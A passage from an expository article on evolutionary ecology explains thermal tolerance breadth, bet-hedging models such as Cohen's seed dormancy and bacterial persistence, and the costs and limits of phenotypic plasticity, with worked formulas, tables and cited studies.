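ln G = constant − (c/2) ln V − T/(2V)

and the best variance is T/c. If performance adds up instead, across places or within a lifetime, the best variance is T(1 − c)/c, where T is the variance being added over. With a standard deviation of 4 degrees, the results are:

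| Cost c | Peak after doubling the breadth | Best breadth, multiplying | Best breadth, adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4.0 | as narrow as possible |
| 0.5 | 71% | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 12.6 | 12.0 |
| 0 | 100% | no limit | no limit |

The equality V = T holds only for a fixed area. In the multiplying column, doubling the standard deviation of the temperature should still double the best breadth for any fixed penalty on breadth above zero.

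The case for specialists when performance adds up is much more sensitive to the assumed penalty for breadth. At half that penalty, variation in space alone already favours a breadth of 4 degrees. So variation in space, and variation within a lifetime when performance adds up, favour specialists only if the penalty is steep. If there is no penalty, nothing in these models stops the curve from widening indefinitely.

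It is uncertain how much performance generalists give up in nature. Knies (2009) calls the trade-off between thermal specialists and generalists a common assumption. Biologists have seen such trade-offs in individual enzymes but rarely in the performance of whole organisms. Weak tests may be part of the reason. Studies that measure performance at only two or three temperatures can easily miss the peak and so underestimate what a broad genotype gives up. Most of the studies that did find a trade-off measured performance at five or more temperatures across the organism's whole range.

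A related assumption is that curves centred on warm and cold temperatures can be equally high. Low temperatures slow chemical reactions, so warm-adapted types might reach higher peaks, a pattern that biologists call "hotter is better". Knies notes, however, that within-species comparisons of running speed in invertebrates and growth in caterpillars had not shown this pattern. If it holds, the best optimum in Lynch and Gabriel's model lies somewhat above the average temperature, because the higher peak raises fitness more than the small mismatch lowers it.

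Breadth may also adapt less readily than the optimum. *Adapting to variable thermal environments* describes a model of marine phytoplankton that uses real sea-surface temperatures and assumes a trade-off between maximum growth rate and breadth. The simulated phytoplankton evolved to match the average temperature they experienced, but adapted less to the range of temperatures.

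## Bet-hedging in unpredictable environments

Bet-hedging, which gives up some average fitness for steadier growth, takes two forms. A conservative bet-hedger has one safe phenotype. It may tolerate a wide range of temperatures, or multiply by 1.2 whatever the weather, like the generalist on the wet and dry plain. A diversified bet-hedger produces several phenotypes at random, like the genotype that made equal numbers of wet and dry specialists and multiplied by 1.25 every year. Villa Martín, Muñoz and Pigolotti (2018), in *Bet-hedging strategies in expanding populations*, use terms from game theory to describe conservative bet-hedging as a less risky pure strategy and diversified bet-hedging as a mixed strategy.

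A type hedges only if it gives up some arithmetic mean fitness. The generalist at 1.2 is hedging, because each specialist has an arithmetic mean of 1.25. A generalist at 1.4 isn't, because its fitness is both higher on average and steadier than the specialists'. *Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* defines hedging as reversible variation among genetically identical individuals that lowers arithmetic mean fitness and raises geometric mean fitness. By this definition, the 50:50 mixture isn't quite a hedge when wet and dry years are equally common, because it has the same arithmetic mean as either specialist. When one kind of year is more common, mixing does lower the arithmetic mean relative to the specialist suited to that kind of year.

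Real organisms can be hard to classify too. *Effect of Seed Position on Parental Plant on Proportion of Seeds Produced* describes an annual plant, *Isatis violascens*, whose seeds have two levels of dormancy, so some germinate in autumn and others in spring. The paper calls this diversified hedging because one plant makes both kinds of seed, and also conservative hedging because the plant avoids losing everything when an autumn generation fails. But every diversified hedger avoids total loss this way, so the second label adds little.

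### What variance costs

The approximation for the geometric mean also has a logarithmic form. If G is the geometric mean and m the arithmetic mean of the growth factors, then

ln G ≈ ln m − variance / (2m²)

Each growth factor can be written as m(1 + d), where d is its proportional departure from the mean, m. Its logarithm is ln m + ln(1 + d), and for small d, ln(1 + d) is close to d − d²/2. Over many generations, d averages zero and d² averages variance/m², which gives the formula.

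The formula is inaccurate when departures from the mean are large. It gives the wet specialist on the plain a geometric mean of 1.04, but the true value is 1.0. It also treats rare disasters and rare windfalls alike. Suppose one type multiplies by 1.1 in nine years out of ten and by 0.1 in the tenth, while a second type multiplies by 0.9 in nine years and by 1.9 in the tenth. Both have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.09, so the formula gives 0.96 for each. The true values are 0.87 for the type with disasters and 0.97 for the type with windfalls.

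The error can be much larger. A type that doubles in nine years out of ten and leaves no offspring in the tenth will certainly go extinct, but the formula gives it a growth factor of 1.7 a year. The approximation is least reliable for rare disasters like this, which biologists would most like to use it for because they are a common reason to expect organisms to hedge.

*Phenotypic heterogeneity in temporally fluctuating environments* (Browning and Hamis, 2025) shows that, in continuous time, a single type's long-run growth rate is exactly its mean growth rate minus half the variance if the fluctuations are uncorrelated from one moment to the next. In one of the paper's examples, fast-growing cells have a mean rate of 1 per hour and a variance of 1, so their long-run rate is 0.5. Nearly dormant cells have a mean of 0.3 and hardly vary, so their long-run rate is just under 0.3. A population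 that keeps about 32 percent of its cells dormant grows at 0.56, faster than either type alone. By the same equations, keeping a few dormant cells would raise the population's long-run growth rate even if those cells slowly died off, at up to 0.05 per hour, because they reduce fluctuations in the population's growth and tend to do better when the fast cells do worse.

### How many of each kind

On the plain, the best mixture depends on how common wet years are. Let p be the probability of a wet year and q the share of seeds that are wet specialists. The genotype multiplies by 2q + 0.5(1 − q), or 0.5 + 1.5q, in a wet year and by 2 − 1.5q in a dry one. The logarithm of its geometric mean is

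ln G = p · ln(0.5 + 1.5q) + (1 − p) · ln(2 − 1.5q)

Setting the slope to zero gives p(2 − 1.5q) = (1 − p)(0.5 + 1.5q), and therefore

q = (2.5p − 0.5) / 1.5

| Share of wet years | Best share of wet specialists | Arithmetic mean of best population | Geometric mean of best population | Geometric mean of wet specialists alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 67% | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
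| 70% | 83% | 1.45 | 1.36 | 1.32 |
| 80% | 100% | 1.70 | 1.52 | 1.52 |

If conditions are wet 70 percent of the time, wet specialists alone would have an arithmetic mean of 1.55, so the hedger gives up 0.10 in arithmetic mean to gain 0.04 in long-run growth.

Hedging helps only when between 20 and 80 percent of years are wet. If a genotype that makes only wet specialists replaces a few of them with dry specialists, each replacement leaves a quarter as many offspring as the original seed in a wet year and four times as many in a dry year. With p as the fraction of wet years, the switch helps when 0.25p + 4(1 − p) > 1, or p < 0.8. The threshold depends on how badly a specialist does in the wrong weather. If the wrong weather killed every specialist, the best share of wet specialists would be p, and making some dry ones would help however rare dry years were.

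For traits that vary continuously, bet-hedging also has a threshold of environmental variation. In Lynch and Gabriel's model, if each individual's breadth of tolerance is fixed, random differences in optimum among a clone's members are advantageous only when the temperature's standard deviation is larger than that breadth. *Bet-hedging as a complex interaction among developmental instability, environmental heterogeneity, dispersal* reports simulations in which variation over time had to pass a threshold before selection favoured much random variation among offspring. Environmental variation in space selected for similar amounts of variation among offspring, contrary to some earlier claims, and variation in both time and space selected for far more than either alone.

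### Seeds that wait

An annual plant can also spread its risk over several years by leaving some seeds dormant. Dan Cohen analysed this in *Optimizing Reproduction in a Randomly Varying Environment* (1966). In the simplest version of his model, each year is good with probability p. A seed that germinates yields Y new seeds in a good year and none in a bad year. A dormant seed survives to the next year with probability s.

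If a fraction g of the seeds germinates, the population multiplies by gY + (1 − g)s in a good year and by (1 − g)s in a bad one. So

ln G = p · ln(gY + (1 − g)s) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − g)s)

At the best fraction the slope is zero:

p(Y − s) / (s + g(Y − s)) = (1 − p) / (1 − g)

which simplifies to

g = (pY − s) / (Y − s)

If 60 percent of years are good, a plant yields 10 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and 80 percent of dormant seeds survive each year, the best fraction of seeds to germinate each year is (6 − 0.8) / (10 − 0.8), or about 0.57.

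| Fraction germinating | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.30 | 3.56 | 0.56 | 2.36 | 1.70 |
| 0.57 | 6.00 | 0.35 | 3.74 | 1.92 |
| 0.90 | 9.08 | 0.08 | 5.48 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean is highest when every seed germinates, but then the first bad year wipes out the population.

When plants yield many seeds, the best fraction of seeds to germinate is close to the probability of a good year and depends little on anything else. Raising the yield from 10 to 100 only moves it from 0.57 to 0.60. When yields are low, the best fraction also depends heavily on how many dormant seeds survive. With a yield of 2, it is 0.56 if a fifth of them survive and 0.33 if four-fifths do.

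The result also depends on bad years being very bad. If a seed that germinates in a bad year still leaves b new seeds on average, every seed should germinate when 1/s is at least p/Y + (1 − p)/b. In the example, this happens once b reaches about 0.34, so dormancy has no benefit even when bad years yield only about one new seed for every three that germinate.

### Shared and separate luck

Bet-hedging lowers the variance of a genotype's growth, which isn't the same as the variance in how many offspring each individual leaves. Suppose that N individuals carry a genotype, that the number of offspring per individual has a variance of σ², and that ρ is the average correlation between two carriers' success. The variance of the genotype's growth factor is then

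σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

When N is large, this is close to ρσ², because independent variation averages out across the carriers and leaves only the variation they share, such as the effect of a drought that hits them all. If individuals leave 2 offspring on average with a standard deviation of 1, variance lowers ln G by about 0.125 when their outcomes are perfectly correlated, and by about 0.0001 when there are 1,000 of them with independent outcomes.

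A conservative hedger reduces σ², and a diversified hedger reduces ρ. In the 50:50 mixture on the plain, each plant's success varies as much as any specialist's. But wet and dry specialists succeed in opposite years, so the average correlation across the genotype is zero.

A bird in a large population gains almost nothing by spreading its eggs over several nests if predators find nests independently of each other. Individuals may even do better by taking risks. If an animal's fitness rises more and more steeply with the amount of food it gets, a gamble gives it higher expected fitness than a safe option with the same average payoff. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019) simulated this in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* and found that risk-prone strategies evolved in fine-grained environments, where individuals'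 fortunes are less correlated.

Whether bet-hedging helps also depends on how the population grows. Villa Martín and colleagues consider a safe phenotype with a constant growth rate and a risky one whose rate depends on the environment. If the population is well mixed and the proportions of the two types stay constant, its long-run growth rate is the average of their long-run rates, weighted by those proportions, so the fastest-growing population always consists of one type.

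The plants on the plain show why. A wet specialist that grows continuously has a growth rate of 0.69 per year if it doubles in a wet year, and −0.69 if it halves in a dry one. If the genotype constantly restored a 50:50 mixture, the growth rates of the two forms would cancel at every moment and the population wouldn't grow. The annual mixture multiplies by 1.25 because each form grows for a whole year before new seeds restore the proportions. According to Villa Martín and colleagues, a mixture can be best in a well-mixed population only if the model includes separate generations, a limited rate of switching between phenotypes, or an environment with no correlation from one moment to the next.

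Mixing safe and risky types can help again when a population spreads into new territory. The speed of its front rises with the square root of its growth rate, so an increase in growth rate adds less speed than an equal decrease takes away. In one of their examples, the safe type grows at a rate of 1, and the risky type at 2 in favourable conditions and 0.25 in adverse ones. If conditions change slowly over time, the front moves fastest when a third of the population is risky, but by their formula this is only about 1 percent faster than when everyone is safe.

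### Small populations

The geometric mean argument assumes a population so large that chance deaths don't matter. Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis (2026), in *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments*, simulated populations in which they do matter. In their model, the environment alternates at random between good and harsh spells of equal average length. One phenotype multiplies quickly in good spells and dies quickly in harsh ones, while the other, a "persister", multiplies and dies slowly. Each individual inherits a probability of producing fast offspring, and this probability occasionally mutates. A cap limits the size of the population.

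With the population capped at 100, growth was fastest when about 80 percent of offspring were the fast-growing type, while extinction was least likely when almost all were persisters. Populations evolved a mixture between these two. When the researchers raised the cap, the evolved mixture moved closer to the one with the fastest growth. A second pair of phenotypes, each suited to one environment, showed the same pattern, but populations had to be larger to reach the fastest-growing mixture.

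Population size has this effect because a larger population is less likely to go extinct but has almost the same average growth rate. Harsh spells last one time unit on average. In a harsh spell, 100 fast individuals dwindle to about one in 4.6 units, and about 1 percent of harsh spells last that long. About 0.01 percent last long enough to reduce 10,000 individuals to about one.

When a simulated population died out, the researchers started another, and then averaged over the whole record. Populations with safer strategies lasted longer, so they made up more of that record. Part of the shift toward safety therefore probably comes from safer populations surviving longer, rather than from safer individuals outcompeting riskier ones within a population.

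Smith and colleagues found a similar shift in a seed-bank model that includes crowding and chance deaths. The germination fraction that gives a new variant the best chance of taking over is lower than the one that maximises its geometric mean fitness. When Smith and colleagues repeatedly chose successful variants by their chance of taking over, the population evolved to keep more seeds dormant.

Chance deaths in small populations can make bet-hedging worthwhile even in a constant environment. In *Bet-hedging against Demographic Fluctuations*, Xue and Leibler (2018) model a species that lives in patches, each with room for 100 individuals, and founds new patches with single migrants. One phenotype has a birth rate of 2 and a death rate of 1, so it grows quickly, but half the lines that start from one individual die out by chance. The other has rates of 0.5 and 0.1, so it grows less than half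 as fast, but only a fifth of its lines die out. The second phenotype does best when migration is rare, because patches are mostly full and the species' growth is limited by whether founders' lines survive. The first does best when migration is frequent, and at intermediate rates the species spreads fastest with a mixture of the two.

### Telling hedging from noise

Variation among genetically identical individuals is not good evidence of hedging, because random fluctuations in gene activity cause variation in nearly all living systems (Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues, 2011, *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria*). This variation needs no evolutionary explanation, although selection may come to exploit it.

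The biologist Andrew Simons proposed a scale in 2011 for judging claims of bet-hedging. *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* sets out its six categories, from weakest to strongest:

1. a trait that might be a hedge,
2. measurements of the environmental variation it would hedge against,
3. evidence that genotypes differ in how variable they are, or a genetic mechanism for the variability,
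4. evidence that the different phenotypes differ in fitness,
5. experiments in which the strategy raises geometric mean fitness in a fluctuating environment,
6. a match between the observed amount of variation and the predicted optimum.

The same paper claims the first three categories for fruit flies. Individual flies differ in how strongly they prefer light. Light and temperature fluctuate more in Finland than in Kenya, and strains from the two countries differ in how variable their preferences are, even after generations in the laboratory. Researchers can still only guess whether a fly's preference affects its survival or reproduction, so the case does not reach the fourth category.

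The yeast paper lists further criteria, which it describes as generally accepted. The individuals must be genetically identical, cell lineages must be able to switch back and forth between states, and the environment must change so unpredictably that sensing the change would burden the organism more than it helped. The last criterion is probably the hardest to meet, since it requires knowing how much sensing would have burdened an organism that doesn't do it.

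### Bacteria that switch at random

Bacterial persistence is one of the best-known candidates for bet-hedging. A population of genetically identical *E. coli* contains a few cells, called persisters, that have stopped growing and can survive an antibiotic that kills the rest. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* puts their share of a fast-growing population at one cell in a million. Persisters aren't resistant mutants, because a population grown from a single persister contains no more persisters than any other. Browning and Hamis report that mutants that produce more persisters have an advantage where stress is frequent but can lose where it is less frequent, as we would expect of a hedge.

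A persister share of one in a million is a very small hedge, though. Suppose that in each generation a cell either divides or persists, and that every persister survives. By Cohen's formula, with Y = 2 and s = 1, the best share of persisters is twice the probability of disaster, so one in a million would suit a disaster that comes once in two million generations. The calculation is crude, because exposure to antibiotics can last many generations and *E. coli* often grows slowly in nature. Bacteria also form persisters in response to stress, which is plasticity rather than hedging.

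In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009) watched random switching evolve in the laboratory. They grew twelve lines of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* alternately in still and shaken broth. Each round lasted until some cells formed colonies that looked different from the founder's. The researchers then discarded the founder's type and started the next round from a single colony of a new type. They compare this regime to an immune system that recognises and destroys whichever form of a microbe is common.

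For eight rounds, new mutations supplied the new colonies. In the ninth, two of the twelve lines produced bacteria that switched at random between making a thick capsule and making none, so they formed two kinds of colony without further mutation. Both lines kept switching for the remaining seven rounds. Switching did not evolve in any of the control lines, in which the researchers always kept the ancestral colony type.

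The researchers sequenced one of the switching types and found nine mutations. The last, in a gene called *carB*, causes the switching. Inserting it into the immediate ancestor produced switching, and removing it from the switching type stopped it. When the researchers replayed one round many times, switching evolved in 3 of 36 populations that started from the immediate ancestor and in none of 138 that started from the original strain. The mutation also causes switching in the original strain, but it seems to lower that strain's fitness, while it raises the immediate ancestor's.

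So the mutation probably spread at first because it helped the cells compete with their immediate ancestor, and hedging explains why it lasted. The researchers tested the hedging explanation by repeating the regime but ignoring the colonies that switching produced. New mutants then drove the switching type to extinction every time.

This is strong evidence that selection can maintain random switching, but the conditions were unusual. Because each round was founded from a single colony, the switching bacteria didn't have to compete with faster-growing rivals, which removed most of the disadvantage of hedging. The two forms also weren't specialists in still and shaken broth, since populations that started mostly with capsules grew about as well in still broth as those that started mostly without. In Rainey and colleagues' account of later modelling, being different from the last common form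 matters more under such selection than being suited to the next environment. The experiment therefore resembles a microbe evading an immune system more than a plant facing wet and dry years.

Experiments with ordinary fluctuation have been less successful at producing switching types. Rainey and colleagues describe an experiment in which Freed and others put *Salmonella* through seven bouts of alternating selection. Some genes had very noisy activity, but no new switching type evolved. Seven bouts may be too few, since *Pseudomonas* took nine rounds under much harsher selection. One member of Rainey's team also tried to select for opposite changes in a single gene and failed. A bacterium that becomes resistant to an antibiotic through a change in one gene usually becomes sensitive again through a change in a different one, so selection does not act on a single switch.

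### Fish eggs and desert seeds

Field biologists have suggested many forms of bet-hedging in nature. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* mentions breeding more than once, dormancy of varying length and offspring of varying size. *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability* tested for hedging in annual killifish, a promising case because they live in pools that dry up and their eggs wait in the mud for the next rains. If embryos hedge by developing at different speeds, those speeds should vary more in species or populations with less predictable pools, but the study found no such link.

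The evidence for seeds is better. Desert Laboratory's *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks* summarises 21 years of records of winter annuals at Tumamoc Hill in Arizona. Rainfall during the growing season drives yearly changes in how well the plants reproduce, but some species are more sensitive to it than others. The species whose reproductive success varies most have the lowest germination fractions, as Cohen's reasoning predicts.

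In 2014, Jennifer Gremer and Lawrence Venable went further and compared the observed germination fractions with the fraction that would be best for each species. Their models accurately predicted lower germination in species whose seeds survive well in the soil and whose seedlings have very variable success. This comes close to the strongest category on Simons' scale. But the species also differ in many other ways that might affect germination. Comparing populations of a single species would reduce that problem, though biologists have rarely done so.

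Genetically identical seeds of thale cress, a common laboratory plant, germinate at different times under the same conditions. Abley, Goswami and Locke (2024) show in *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* how these differences could protect a plant against unpredictable lethal stress, but write that biologists know relatively little about how the differences arise.

Gremer, Kimball and Venable used long-term records of 12 species to study the value of germinating in particular years and at particular times within a year, in *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*. They distinguish spreading risk from timing germination to match good conditions, and point out that a plant can do both. A low germination fraction in a single year could therefore mean that the plant is hedging or that its seeds detected signs of a bad season.

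## Phenotypic plasticity, its costs and its limits

A desert seed that stays dormant because it has detected signs of a bad season is showing phenotypic plasticity. An organism that always had accurate information and could always produce the best form would outgrow every specialist, generalist and mixture described so far. Murren, Auld and colleagues (2015), in *Constraints on the evolution of phenotypic plasticity*, call this perfect plasticity and conclude from its rarity that something must limit plasticity. Biologists long assumed that plasticity was costly, but they have found the cost very hard to measure.

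### From cue to phenotype

Plasticity takes three steps. The organism senses a cue, such as day length or the smell of a predator. It then develops in a particular way or switches state. Finally, it meets the conditions that the cue indicated, which its new form may or may not suit.

A genotype's reaction norm is the range of phenotypes it produces across different environments. In the simplest case it is a straight line:

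z = k + bE

Here z is the trait, E is the environmental variable, k is the part of the trait that doesn't respond to E, and b is the slope, which measures how plastic the genotype is. If a plant's stem is 10 centimetres long in full sun and gains 1 centimetre for every 10 percent of shade, then k is 10 centimetres and b is 0.1 centimetres per percent. A genotype with b = 0 grows a stem of the same length at every level of shade.

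A tolerance curve plots fitness against the environment, while a reaction norm plots a trait against it, and the two can have very different shapes. For example, a plant that grows a much longer stem in shade than in sun has a steep reaction norm, but the longer stem may allow it to set as much seed in shade as in sun, which would make its tolerance curve flat.

A steep reaction norm isn't always an adaptation. Starved plants are small because they lack food, whether or not smallness helps them. Van Kleunen and Fischer (2005), in *Constraints on the evolution of adaptive phenotypic plasticity in plants*, found few proven examples of adaptive plasticity in plants and suggested that most plastic responses may be passive in this way.

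Some responses are reversible. A bacterium that makes an enzyme when it senses a sugar can stop when the sugar runs out. Others are permanent, such as wing colour in the large white butterfly, the subject of *Fitness Costs of Thermal Reaction Norms for Wing Melanisation*. Temperature during development affects how dark the wings become, and the adult can't change them. A permanent response is therefore useful only if the cue predicts conditions much later in life. With a reversible response, the organism can adjust to current conditions and correct mistakes, but it has to keep its sensory and switching machinery working throughout its life.

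### Where the steps fail

In 1998, DeWitt, Sih and Wilson divided the obstacles to plasticity into costs and limits. Plasticity has a cost if a plastic organism is less fit than a fixed one with the same phenotype. It has a limit if a plastic organism can't produce as good a phenotype as a fixed one can. Their five costs and four limits correspond roughly to the steps as follows.

| Step | Costs | Limits |
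|---|---|---|
| Sensing the cue | Maintaining the machinery, gathering information | Unreliable cues |
| Developing or switching | Producing the form, imprecise development | Lag, restricted range, late add-on forms |
| Any step | Genetic side effects | |

An organism has to maintain its plastic machinery even if it never uses it. According to *The evolution of neurosensation provides opportunities and constraints for phenotypic plasticity*, this machinery includes the enzymes and signalling molecules that detect the environment, process the information and produce the response. The water flea *Daphnia pulex*, for example, must be able to detect chemicals from an insect predator even when no predator is around. Scheiner and Berrigan (1998), in *The Genetics of Phenotypic Plasticity. VIII. The Cost of Plasticity*, set out to measure both this maintenance cost and the production cost, which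 the animal incurs only when it responds.

Gathering information can take time and energy too. A young animal learning to feed has to try several methods, and it feeds poorly until it finds one that works. A cue can still mislead, as when a warm week in February brings a fruit tree into bud before the last frost. Some cues are more reliable. Rapacka-Zdonczyk (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, describes bacteria that don't photosynthesise but respond to light by switching on protective programmes before the drying that tends to follow.

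At the second step, plastic development may be less precise than fixed development. A snail that adjusts its shell to the predators nearby might miss its target shape by more than a snail that always builds the same shell. *Plasticity via feedback reduces the cost of developmental instability* lists this imprecision among the most commonly discussed costs of plasticity. Feedback could reduce this cost because an organism that monitors its own form can correct errors as it grows.

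The response may also come too late. Rabbers, van Heerden and colleagues (2015) point out in *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* that a bacterium that starts making an antibiotic-degrading enzyme only after it senses the drug can suffer irreparable damage before it has made enough. It could avoid the delay by making the enzyme all the time, or the population could keep a few cells prepared, which is diversified bet-hedging. Rapacka-Zdonczyk describes a similar problem in bacteria under oxidative stress, which go through a period of damage and extra mutations if they are slow to activate a regulator called OxyR.

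Plasticity can also fail because development can't change a trait far enough. Many plants lengthen their stems in the shade, but this stops helping when the neighbours are too tall, according to *Phenotypic Plasticity and Selection*. A fixed genotype that specialises in one form might reach more extreme versions of it. *Characterization, costs, cues and future perspectives of phenotypic plasticity* supports this idea by pointing out that plastic changes within a species are often smaller than the differences between species.

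Timing also restricts the range. *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* explains that switching to another course becomes harder for an organism as development uses up time and resources. DeWitt and colleagues also proposed that a form added late might work less well than one built in from the start. For example, one species of ciliate, a single-celled organism, grows wings on its sides that make it harder for a predator to swallow, but wings added to a finished cell might protect it less than a body that was wide all along.

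The environment can change even when an organism responds to it successfully. The ciliate's predator, for example, develops a wider gape in response, though this doesn't cancel the ciliate's defence.

Finally, genes that make an organism plastic can affect other traits. In rice, the genomic regions associated with plasticity in grain-head weight also affect the plant's total mass. Such side effects can be harmful, but they can also cause plasticity to spread even when it has no benefit of its own.

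### What a cue is worth

The plants on the wet and dry plain had no cues. Suppose instead that every seed senses a cue before the season starts, perhaps soil moisture, and grows into the specialist that suits the indicated weather. The cue is right with probability a, and wet and dry years are still equally common.

If each seed senses only the soil beside it, the seeds may err independently. In a large population, a fraction a then has the right form and multiplies by 2, while the rest multiply by 0.5. Each year, the population multiplies by

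2a + 0.5(1 − a) = 0.5 + 1.5a

At an accuracy of 0.8, the formula gives 1.7. A 50:50 mixture produced without a cue reaches 1.25, so plasticity does better unless its cost reduces growth by more than about 26 percent. At an accuracy of 0.5, the formula also gives 1.25, because each seed in effect responds at random, which produces a 50:50 mixture.

Now suppose that the weather before the season misleads every seed at once. The whole population doubles with probability a and halves with probability 1 − a, and its geometric mean is

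2^a × 0.5^(1 − a) = 2^(2a − 1)

This is 1.52 at an accuracy of 0.8. Beating the mixture requires 2a − 1 to exceed log₂ 1.25, which is about 0.32, so a must exceed about 0.66.

| Accuracy of the cue | Growth, independent errors | Highest cost at which plasticity still wins | Growth, shared errors | Highest cost at which plasticity still wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | none | 1.00 | loses |
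| 0.6 | 1.40 | 11% | 1.15 | loses |
| 0.7 | 1.55 | 19% | 1.32 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 1.70 | 26% | 1.52 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 32% | 1.74 | 28% |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 38% | 2.00 | 38% |

The table assumes that every seed follows the cue, but a genotype can also have only some of its seeds follow a shared cue. After a cue for wet weather, the chance of a wet year is the cue's accuracy, a, so the earlier formula for the best mixture applies with a in place of the share of wet years. At an accuracy of 0.6, the genotype does best if two-thirds of its seeds take the indicated form and one-third take the other. It then grows by a factor of 1.28, compared with 1.15 if every seed follows the cue and 1.25 if none does. At an accuracy of 0.8 or higher, the genotype does best if every seed follows the cue.

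In this example, any cue better than chance is beneficial if it has no cost, but at an accuracy of 0.6 a cost of just over 2 percent cancels the benefit. Murren and colleagues cite a similar result from simulations by Arnoldini and others, in which unreliable signals favoured populations where only some individuals respond.

When a trait is continuous, an organism can follow a cue partway by responding less strongly. Tufto found that the maximum plastic adaptation equals the squared correlation between the cue and the best phenotype. To see why, suppose the cue equals the best phenotype plus a random error. If the best phenotype has variance M and the error has variance N, the best straight-line prediction from the cue has slope M/(M + N), which is also the squared correlation. If the correlation is 0.8, an organism whose cue indicates a summer 10 degrees warmer than average should prepare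 for one only 6.4 degrees warmer.

An organism that responds too weakly to match its environment may be making the best use of poor information. The mismatch alone therefore doesn't show that the costs of plasticity limited its response.

### The cost of a form and the cost of flexibility

Murren and colleagues argue that biologists often confuse the cost of plasticity with the cost of a phenotype. They imagine three genotypes of the water flea *Daphnia*. One always grows a short head spine of 200 micrometres, another always grows a long one of 800, and the third grows a long spine only if it senses predators. The fitness values below are invented.

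| Genotype | Spine without predators | Spine with predators | Fitness without predators | Fitness with predators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Always long | 800 | 800 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Plastic | 200 | 800 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In water without predators, a long spine lowers fitness by 0.40. This is a cost of the phenotype, so it also applies to the fixed long-spined genotype. With predators around, the short spine lowers fitness instead. The cost of plasticity is the 0.05 by which the plastic genotype's fitness falls below that of a fixed genotype with the same spine. Murren and colleagues expect such a cost in every environment, even where the animal never responds, because the animal carries the machinery for plasticity everywhere. A production cost would be an exception, since it arises only when the animal makes the form.

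The plastic genotype in the table still does better than a fixed genotype despite a small cost of plasticity, if both environments are common. The cost matters mainly where one environment is rare, because a fixed genotype then does nearly as well without plasticity.

### Measuring the cost

To look for a cost, biologists usually raise many genotypes in two environments and record a trait and fitness. They then fit an equation to the results from one environment:

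fitness = β0 + β1 × trait + β2 × plasticity

Plasticity here is usually the difference between a genotype's trait values in the two environments. Because the equation includes the trait itself, β2 estimates how fitness changes with plasticity among genotypes that have the same trait value. A negative β2 indicates a cost of plasticity, while a positive one indicates that fixed genotypes are at a disadvantage, which biologists call a cost of canalisation. For the water fleas in predator-filled water, comparing the two genotypes with 800-micrometre spines gives a β2 of −0.05 per 600 micrometres of plasticity.

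Van Buskirk and Steiner collected 536 estimates of plasticity's effect on fitness in a 2009 synthesis. Murren and colleagues report that 262 were positive, 262 were negative and 12 were zero, as we would expect if plasticity had no effect on fitness. But about 20 percent were statistically significant in each direction, far more than expected by chance. Murren and colleagues suggest that researchers may have left out nonsignificant results, that small samples may have produced false positives, and that some studies may have counted one effect several times by testing related traits. The even split doesn't show that every effect is zero, because costs in some organisms and advantages in others would also produce this pattern.

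Most estimates in other collections also showed no significant cost. Shamsid‐Deen and Whitney (2026), in *Phenotypic Plasticity in Arabidopsis thaliana Is Fitness‐Neutral, and Costs Are Lacking*, report that only 27 of the 207 analyses of plants that van Kleunen and Fischer had collected, or 13 percent, found a cost. They also cite Auld, Agrawal and Relyea (2009), who assembled 227 pairs of estimates, each pair from two environments, in *Re-evaluating the costs and limits of adaptive phenotypic plasticity*. Sixty-two percent were nonsignificant, and most of the costs they found appeared in only some environments. An organism should incur a maintenance cost in every environment, so this pattern suggests that some of them were production costs or costs of a phenotype.

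Shamsid-Deen and Whitney also ran one of the most recent experiments. They grew 21 strains of thale cress from around the world, with and without a competing grass, fertilizer, and a caterpillar that ate one leaf. Of 1,008 plants, 902 survived to the end. The caterpillars did not noticeably affect the traits, so the analysis covers only competition and fertilizer. For each strain and trait, they measured plasticity by comparing the variation between treatments with the variation within them.

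They found no cost of plasticity in any of eight traits, including height, number of leaves and length of flowering. The table gives the range of their estimates, in standard deviations of seed output per standard deviation of plasticity.

| Where seed output was measured | Response being tested | Lowest coefficient | Highest coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| With competitors | To competition | −0.42 | 0.19 |
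| With fertilizer | To fertilizer | −0.15 | 0.22 |
| Untreated plants | To competition | −0.30 | 0.26 |
| Untreated plants | To fertilizer | −0.24 | 0.58 |

The highest value, 0.58, was the only significant one. Strains that changed their number of leaves more in response to fertilizer set more seed even without it. Overall, plastic strains had neither higher nor steadier seed output than the others, so plasticity seems to have neither helped nor hurt them much.

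With only 21 strains, however, the experiment could miss large costs. By a rough calculation from the published fits, a coefficient needed a magnitude of about 0.5 to 0.7 to be significant after the correction for testing eight traits. The lowest estimate, −0.42 for plasticity in the length of flowering, would be a substantial cost if accurate. Shamsid-Deen and Whitney cite an earlier study of thale cress that found a cost of plasticity in flowering days under different temperatures. Their measure of plasticity also gives a strain a higher score if its plants resemble each other more closely, as well as if its response is larger.

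### Why the costs look small

The costs of plasticity may look small because they are small. The best evidence for this comes from evolution experiments, which don't rely on the equation. If plasticity is costly, selection should remove it from organisms in a constant environment. But mutations can also destroy an ability that no longer matters, so the loss of plasticity alone doesn't show that it was costly.

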